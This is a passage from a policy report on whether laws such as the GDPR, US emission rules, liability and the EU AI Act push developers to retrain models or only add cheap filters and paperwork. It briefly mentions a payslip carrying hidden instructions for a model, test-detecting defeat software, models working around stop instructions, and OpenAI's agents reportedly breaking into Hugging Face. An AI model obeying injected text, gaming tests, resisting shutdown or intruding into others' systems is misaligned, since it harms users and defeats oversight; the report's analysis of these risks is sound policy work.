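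Federated learning, which trains a shared model on people's phones and collects only the updates, has a similar history. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2016 cited a principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. A draft of the GDPR had been public since 2012 and may have encouraged such research, but the law clearly didn't start it. The GDPR does give companies a reason to use these methods, since it doesn't apply to anonymous data. But it sets no value of ε at which data become anonymous, so a company can't be sure its data will be exempt.

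Machine unlearning is more closely connected to the law. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the record. Cao and Yang proposed faster methods in 2015, before the GDPR, but later researchers often cite the right to erasure as a motive.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. This was 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only about 1.4 times faster on a harder image task. The method is poorly suited to frontier models because each small model learns from only a fraction of the data.

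Building privacy into a language model's training is possible, but it substantially reduces the model's performance. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few customers would accept that loss if another measure could satisfy the same legal duty with less effect on performance.

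### Where companies met the duties

For the GDPR, the closest equivalent to changing a model's training is changing what a company's core systems collect, keep and delete. The evidence below is sorted by the four places where a company can meet a duty.

| Where companies met the duty | What they did | How far the law explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Core systems | Stored less data and built deletion systems | Strongly for storage, partly for deletion, little for differential privacy and federated learning |
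| Product-level control | Added privacy settings and "reject all" buttons | Strongly, especially after fines |
| Outside tool | Bought consent banners and other privacy software | Strongly, though many banners broke the rules |
| Documents alone | Wrote records, impact assessments and replies to customers, and appointed officers | Almost entirely |

Companies changed their core systems more than the prediction about cheap controls would suggest, probably because keeping less data was itself cheap. It saved storage fees and reduced both the work of answering requests and the damage from a breach. Companies did less where compliance slowed a database or weakened a product.

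A measurable duty also helped, because a regulator can more easily count the clicks needed to refuse cookies than show that a different system design would have protected people better. Large maximum fines weren't enough by themselves. They were in place when the GDPR took effect, yet most banners in the British sample still failed to comply two years later, and vendors returned wherever regulators were inattentive.

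### From personal data to AI models

Regulators have applied the GDPR to frontier developers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to training on one's data. It told the authority that it could not yet correct false statements about people but would erase such statements on request.

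In 2024 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date alone. Blocking filters the answers without changing the model. In both cases OpenAI met a duty about accuracy with product-level controls, as the theory of cheap substitutes predicts.

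The GDPR has affected AI training mainly by influencing which data developers use. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead about a year later, notifying users and giving them a form to object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised in December 2024 that they may order a developer to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data. Losing a model would be expensive, and the developer would have no cheap way to replace it. The threat could make developers more careful about what data they collect, but it would not make their models more controllable.

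The comparison with AI law is strongest on timing and cost. European firms mostly waited to make changes until the GDPR applied, so the recent postponement of parts of the AI Act has probably delayed engineering work as well as paperwork. Large firms also bore the cost of the GDPR more easily than small ones, and frontier AI developers are very large.

The comparison between the GDPR and AI regulation is weaker on the kind of change required. Many companies could comply with the GDPR by doing less of something, such as collecting personal data, whereas a developer asked for faithful explanations or reliable obedience has to produce a quality that researchers can't yet measure well. Auditors have no test of whether a model will stop when told to that is as conclusive as checking whether a customer's record is still in a database. Commercial demand could still do more for controllability than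 it did for privacy, because many customers would pay for a model that follows instructions, whereas customers gain little from a company's deletion system.

The GDPR may soon require less of AI developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of its digital omnibus package. The EU has since adopted the package's changes to the AI Act but is still negotiating those to the GDPR, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi.

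The member states agreed their position in October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected a narrower definition of personal data. But they would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, and would clarify the legal basis for training on personal data generally. They would also let websites skip the consent request for some cookies, such as those that measure audiences. Final talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and work there has paused because of a split in its largest party group, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

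## Evidence from car emissions, medical implants and hiring audits

Many companies could comply with the GDPR by keeping less data. Carmakers had no such easy option in 1970, when the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set exhaust limits that no car on sale could meet.

### Limits that no existing car could meet

The amendments required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 models, and required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from 1976 models. Manufacturers faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that exceeded the limits, roughly three times the price of an average new car.

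Economists call such rules technology-forcing because the technology to meet them did not exist when Congress set them (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). Lawmakers knew this and mostly saw no other way to motivate the industry, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade body for makers of emission-control equipment.

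Customers were unlikely to pay for the change, since exhaust mostly harms other people. Johnson reports in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars. Myers supported the law for that reason.

The deadlines for the emission limits slipped. The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for a year if carmakers could not meet them, so the agency had to find out what carmakers could achieve. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel describes hearings on this question between 1972 and 1975. A 1969 antitrust settlement barred the carmakers from sharing emissions research, which left the agency short of information.

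In 1972 the EPA refused to suspend the 1975 limits, but an appeals court made it reconsider. In 1973 the agency postponed them and set weaker interim limits, with stricter ones for California. More delays followed. In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

Even the interim limits were strict enough to put catalytic converters in most new American cars by 1975. A converter passes exhaust over a ceramic honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA required these cars to run on unleaded gasoline, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes.

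A catalytic converter cleans exhaust after it leaves the engine, so it is closer to a filter on a model's outputs than to a change in the model's training. Honda instead redesigned the combustion process, and its engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter.

Later limits pushed the rest of the industry some way in the same direction. The three-way converters that became common around 1981 also remove nitrogen oxides, but they work well only when the engine's ratio of air to fuel is almost exactly right. Carmakers therefore added oxygen sensors and computers that adjusted the fuel continuously. In the earlier cost example, a developer used a cheap filter instead of retraining its model. Carmakers also started with an add-on, but under a stricter limit it no longer worked without changes to the engine.

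*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) compares patents on emission control with the history of American standards from 1970 to 1998. It finds that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response to the standards. The working-paper version, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, also draws on interviews with experts and presents the result as support for the Porter hypothesis.

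Patent counts can't show what carmakers would have done without the law, and the oil shocks of the 1970s gave them another reason to work on combustion. But high fuel prices don't explain their investment in the catalytic converter, which has no benefit for the driver beyond meeting the rules, so the law very probably caused that investment.

### Liability and research spending

The effect of liability on research is harder to predict than that of an emissions standard, which sets a target in grams per mile. Under liability, a company learns how a court will judge its product only after someone has been hurt.

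In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each company's legal risk by what it paid for liability insurance. At the average level of risk in their sample, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%. If intensity means research spending as a share of sales, a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research spent 4.6%. Liability costs increased innovation when they were low to moderate but reduced it when they were very high. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits with companies trying to design safer products.

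The study compares different companies at a single point in time, so causation could run in the other direction. A company that invents more also sells more untried products, so its insurer may charge it more.

Legal pressure on a product's users can also affect the companies that make it. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) summarise their earlier finding that medical-device patenting fell significantly after some American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Apparently doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying devices that made injuries less likely, and manufacturers had been developing such devices to meet that demand. Like the bank in the lending example, a doctor buys technology from someone else and is held responsible for the results. This is probably the best evidence from outside AI that a deployer's legal risk can influence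 a supplier's research.

### Why DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

Galasso and Luo (2019) studied a case where liability had the opposite effect. In the 1980s the American company Vitek led the market for artificial jaw joints, made with a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont instead, in 651 lawsuits.

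DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Over the same period, patients with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers left the market too. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers said they would not supply implant makers.

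Galasso and Luo use a small model to explain the decision. A supplier sells a material to implant makers at price p, on a scale where nobody will pay more than 1, and a share 1 − p of them buy. Each unit carries an expected liability cost, l. The supplier's profit from implants is

(p − l)(1 − p)

and the best price is (1 + l)/2. Without liability the price is 0.50, and half of the implant makers buy. If l is 0.4, the price rises to 0.70 and only 30% buy. Once l reaches 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the liability, so the supplier leaves the market. It hardly notices the loss if nearly all of its revenue comes from other industries.

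Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of the other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymer suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost interest in implants.

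Polymer research did not change measurably, even at DuPont. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later.

The number of patents doesn't show whether implants became safer, and some of the lost inventions might have hurt people. Lawsuits may also affect products without affecting patents. Galasso and Luo find in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that device makers launch fewer new products in categories where lawsuits have occurred, but that the firms' patenting doesn't slow down.

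### A model developer as a supplier

Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries, often to small companies that could not pay for the damage from a disaster. Galasso and Luo suggest that large suppliers in AI might withdraw from the riskiest uses, especially if harm is hard to predict and downstream firms tend to go bankrupt when sued.

Suppose 40 start-ups build medical advice tools on one developer's model. One tool injures patients, the start-up fails, and the patients sue the developer. The developer could train the model to give safer advice, or it could forbid medical uses in its terms and keep serving its other customers. If the 40 start-ups bring in little revenue, forbidding medical uses is much cheaper, and the developer's research would change as little as DuPont's did.

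AI differs from the implant case in a few ways. The trials didn't establish that DuPont's polymer was defective, so better polymer research might not have saved the jaw implants. An AI model's own behaviour, however, can cause the injury, and the developer can often change that behaviour. Leaving a market may also cost an AI developer far more than it cost the polymer suppliers. Their revenue from implants was about 0.005% of their revenue from other industries, whereas banks and hospitals are important customers for AI.

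DuPont could also leave the implant market by stopping shipments. A developer that bans medical uses still has a model that answers medical questions, so it would have to filter out those questions or train the model to refuse them. Liability would then change the training, but in the unhelpful way Ramakrishnan warned about.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to current AI regulation because it covers software that scores people. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

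The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 satisfies it if the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

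The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

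The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected applicants, whose lawsuits can cost far more than the city's fines. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per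 day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

The duty to test seems to have led employers to create some records that they might otherwise have avoided creating for fear of lawsuits, but it let them decide who saw those records.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and these gaps can change the result a great deal. In the example above, suppose 20 more women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected all of them. The true selection rate for women is then 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8.

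The duty also falls on the wrong company if the aim is to change the software. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. Employers and their auditors usually can't see the model or its training data. Wright and colleagues found only 13 different reports among the 18, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor.

### How the city enforced the law

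In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

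Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. They write for a firm that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about.

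Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive investigations from the department. The department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

So far, the clearest response has been to avoid the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers have also stepped back, even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think this caution may be useful, because the law makes employers ask whether they need the software. But the published audits can't show whether any vendor has made its model fairer.

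### What the car rules had that the others lacked

| | Car emissions | Implant lawsuits | Hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams of each pollutant per mile | None; courts judge each injury afterwards | A ratio to report, with no pass mark |
| Credible penalty | Large fines, though officials kept moving the deadlines | Years of legal costs, even for a company that won | Small fines and little enforcement in the first two years |
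| Who bears the duty | The carmaker, which designs the car | The material supplier, once the implant maker was bankrupt | The employer, which usually leases the tool |
| Avoidance by reclassifying | Limited, though light trucks had looser limits | Easy; DuPont still sold material for temporary implants | Easy; the employer can say that a person decides |
| Response | Converters, then changes to engines | Suppliers left and implant patenting fell | Few published audits, and some employers dropped the tools |

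Three cases can't show which feature matters most, because the car rules had nearly all of them and the hiring law had almost none. The implant case does show that a large penalty alone doesn't lead to safer engineering. Suppliers faced a severe financial threat, but they had no standard to meet and could easily leave the market, so they left.

A penalty can also be too large to be credible. The EPA was never likely to fine General Motors $10,000 on every car it made, and the carmakers knew that. The interim limits were more credible because the companies could meet them with technology that was nearly ready.

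The ability to reclassify matters a great deal for AI because many duties depend on how much a human is involved. The bank in the lending example could say that its loan officer makes every decision, just as an employer can say that a recruiter does. But American law would still require the bank to explain a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In that respect, the lending rule looks more like the car limits than like Local Law 144.

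Rules that set a measurable target can fail because engineers can design a product to pass the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The rules didn't prevent this pollution, even though they set a numerical limit, carried a penalty and applied to the company responsible. A legal limit on a model's behaviour would need tests that the developer can't predict, or checks on the model in ordinary use.

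### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Researchers have good reason to study the catalytic converter, but their focus on it makes technology-forcing laws look more successful than they are. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) covers the same episode as Vinsel, Johnson, and Lee and colleagues. Laws that changed nothing are harder to study because they leave fewer patents to count.

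Regulation of the same industry worked less well for airbags. Around 1970 American regulators also told carmakers to fit protection that worked without any action by the driver, such as airbags, by July 1973. The rule had a deadline and applied to the companies that designed the cars, but regulators delayed it, rewrote it and in 1981 cancelled it, until the Supreme Court made them reconsider. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 model year. In 1971 it would have been easy to guess wrongly which of the two rules would change cars first.

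The implant study has the opposite bias. Galasso and Luo looked for conditions in which liability does harm, because the two earlier large studies had found that it usually encouraged innovation, so the 36% fall is a poor guide to what an ordinary increase in liability would do. Researchers studied Local Law 144 because it was the first law of its kind, and it may be worse than later ones.

The studies of manufacturers and of malpractice reform are better guides to the usual effect of liability because they cover many companies or states, rather than cases chosen for a dramatic outcome. Both suggest that moderate liability leads to more research. But they measure spending and patents, which don't show whether a company designed a safer product or added a cheap guard to the old one.

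## What the EU AI Act requires and how a provider can comply

The AI Act places most duties on the company that builds the product, as the American car rules do. Like New York's hiring law, it almost never sets a passing score.

The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Apart from bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need approval, such as medical devices. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking and credit scoring.

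New York employers could avoid Local Law 144 by saying that a recruiter makes the decision. The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that only do preparatory work, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and judging someone's finances is profiling. The bank's loan tool is therefore still high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

### Six duties and where a provider can meet them

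Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, control what remains and tell deployers about the rest. This order favours better design over warnings. But the provider chooses the thresholds it tests the system against, and a company that rents a frontier model can usually redesign only the instructions, filters and screens around it. Measures at any of the four places can contribute, and the provider must complete the paperwork whichever it picks.

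A provider can satisfy Article 11 with documents alone. Before selling the system, it must write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, main design choices, data and test results, along with any pre-trained model it took from another company. If the provider doesn't know how that company tested the model, it has to ask.

Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and substantial modifications and let providers and deployers monitor the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, explains how much logging is enough. An authority should be able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system was running as the version sold and within its intended purpose. The events to record include changes in inputs, accuracy and security status. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider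 has to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The published part of the draft does not require a record of what happened inside the model, so a log export is still enough.

Under Article 13, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. A provider can meet most of these requirements with a clear interface and a good manual.

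Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring controllability. A person must be able to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build these measures into the system or leave some of them to the deployer. For the loan tool, a button that ends the batch and a paragraph in the staff manual would probably be enough to comply.

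A stop button may not be enough for an AI agent that works for hours across several of the bank's systems. If an officer stops the agent after it has closed an old loan but before it has opened the replacement, the customer has neither loan. Reaching a safe state then requires either software that can undo the steps or a model that brings its work to a safe stopping point when told to stop. The second option requires changing how the model is trained, and Article 14 could give buyers a reason to pay for that.

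The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy level in its instructions. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but providers can achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, not only through a better model.

The payslip with hidden instructions is a cybersecurity problem under this article because it is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. The provider must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect or respond to such inputs. A scanner that catches hidden text is one such measure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that recent machine-learning research makes these provisions hard to apply. Better training would help more with this duty than with the other five,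 but the article doesn't require it.

Article 10 regulates training by setting quality criteria for the data used to develop a high-risk system. It was written with companies that train their own models in mind, and it is hard to apply when a company rents a model, because that company never sees most of the data.

### Explaining a decision without looking inside the model

In *AI Act*, its overview of the rules, the European Commission says the law is needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. But none of the duties for high-risk systems requires anyone to examine the model's internal workings to find the reason for a decision.

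Article 13 concerns interpreting outputs, but it requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide explanatory information only where applicable, so a provider whose system can explain little has little to describe. Article 14 mentions only the interpretation tools that are available. The "general logic" in the technical documentation is the designers' account of the system, which they can write without knowing why it refused a particular applicant.

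When a decision based on a system listed in Annex III significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused a loan might reply that the tool recommended refusal, a loan officer agreed, and two missed payments counted most. The bank could learn this by rerunning the application through the tool.

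A court could make Article 86 more demanding by ruling that an explanation is meaningful only if it is true to the model's behaviour. The bank would then be in the same position as an American lender, and might pay more for a model that gives faithful reasons. But tests on inputs and outputs might still satisfy the court. As currently worded, the Act creates demand for usable information about outputs and very little demand for interpretability research.

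### Who has to comply when the model is rented

Suppose a small software company builds a loan tool on a frontier model and sells it to the bank. The software company is the provider and has to meet the six duties. The bank is the deployer, so it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank builds the tool itself, it is both provider and deployer. If its staff start using a general chatbot to assess borrowers, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, because it has put the chatbot to a high-risk use.

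The frontier developer is not the provider of the high-risk system in any of these cases. It would be the provider only if it sold its own loan tool. Most of the Act's pressure for controllability and robustness therefore falls on the developer's customers, who can't retrain its model from scratch and may not be able to inspect it.

Article 25 passes some of that pressure back to suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the article in July 2026. When a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share adequate documentation and known failure modes and, where relevant, give access for testing. Breaking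 either duty can lead to a fine.

The original provider can avoid the duty to help such customers by clearly prohibiting anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. DuPont similarly stopped selling to implant makers, but the chatbot's maker can still collect subscriptions from people who ignore the restriction. The provider cannot avoid the duty to have a written agreement this way. But the Act leaves the terms to the parties, and a small software company has little bargaining power against OpenAI or Google.

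Since the summer, customers have also been able to complain to the Commission if they think a model's provider has broken its own duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint can get missing documents for a customer, but it can't easily get them a more robust model, because those duties include few requirements for how well a model must perform in a customer's product.

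### Duties that reach frontier developers directly

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. Under Article 53, providers of these models must document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These are paperwork requirements, but they make models somewhat more auditable.

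Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Only the duty to reduce risks could affect how a model is trained, but the article doesn't specify how to reduce them.

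The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Recital 41 of the EU's 2026 amendments confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

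The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Most concern procedures: writing a safety framework, identifying and analysing risks, reporting on each model and on incidents, and keeping records. Another covers who is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the people responsible must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power.

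Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, is the one most likely to change how developers train models. Its examples include removing harmful material from training data and training the model to refuse certain requests, but also filtering inputs and outputs and releasing the model in stages. A developer can choose among these mitigations as long as the ones it picks are robust enough against people trying to defeat them.

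In two situations, that condition could force a developer to change how it trains a model. One is when the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Users can then delete any filter around the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the model itself. Determined users can often remove refusal training too, which makes the choice of training data more important.

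The other situation involves loss of control, one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If tests showed that a model worked around instructions to stop, the developer would have to retrain it or add monitoring and containment strong enough to make its behaviour tolerable, because a content filter wouldn't solve the problem. The lending bank had no reason to buy this kind of controllability, so demand for it here comes from the law rather than the market.

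The weakness is that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They commit to acting when a model exceeds those criteria, so a developer that sets lenient ones has less to fix. The Commission can challenge the criteria, but it would need evidence about the model, which comes largely from the developer.

A newer rule mentions training more directly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators if they lack adequate safeguards and their "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or functions make such output foreseeable and reproducible. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage limits and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably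 work. If refusal training becomes common among competitors, a developer with only a filter may struggle to argue that it has done enough.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems such as the loan tool now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

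Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption rewards companies for launching early and then not changing the design significantly. It could discourage a software company from replacing its frontier model with a more robust one, if regulators count that as a significant change. If they don't, a company could keep improving its tool for years without meeting the six duties.

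The European Union said the delay was mainly because national authorities weren't ready and the technical standards were late. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means, and a regulator may disagree.

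The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies a quality management system, meaning a company's procedures for developing and maintaining its AI. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and logging went out for comment in May, the logging draft more than 15 months late. DIN, the German standards body, tracks the drafts on accuracy and robustness in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027) and has a separate project for accuracy alone.

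| Duty | Standard | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment in May |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft listed for January 2027 |
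| Accuracy alone (Article 15) | EN 18229-4 | Work began in August |

The standards are arriving roughly in order of how easy their subjects are to specify. A company can already gain a presumption of conformity for its procedures, while experts are still drafting the text on how to judge whether a model is robust. Companies preparing now will spend first on procedures because they can finish that work.

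### Penalties and the first enforcement

A provider that breaks the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking a ban can cost up to €35 million or 7%. For general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At 3%, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

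The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Larger developers seem to have waited for these powers. In March, an official complained that they were hesitant to share information, even for the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). European firms likewise did little about the GDPR before it applied.

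The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on a report by Euractiv, says the requests cover protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what developers did about those evaluators' safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. The question about recommendations could lead a developer to change how it trains its models if an evaluator had recommended that. The other questions concern security and auditability.

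The Commission has since become blunter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When asked about the incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

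A recall would give a developer a much stronger reason to retrain a model than a fine would. It would stop the developer's European sales until the developer fixed the fault, and retraining might be the cheapest way to fix a fault in the model itself. But the Commission has not recalled a model yet, and European businesses that depend on the model would object loudly. As with the $10,000 fine per car, the severity of the penalty makes it harder to use.

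### What compliance costs, and what delay does

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking that the system conformed would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs come to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A company with no quality management system would also have to create one. The study behind the assessment estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance.

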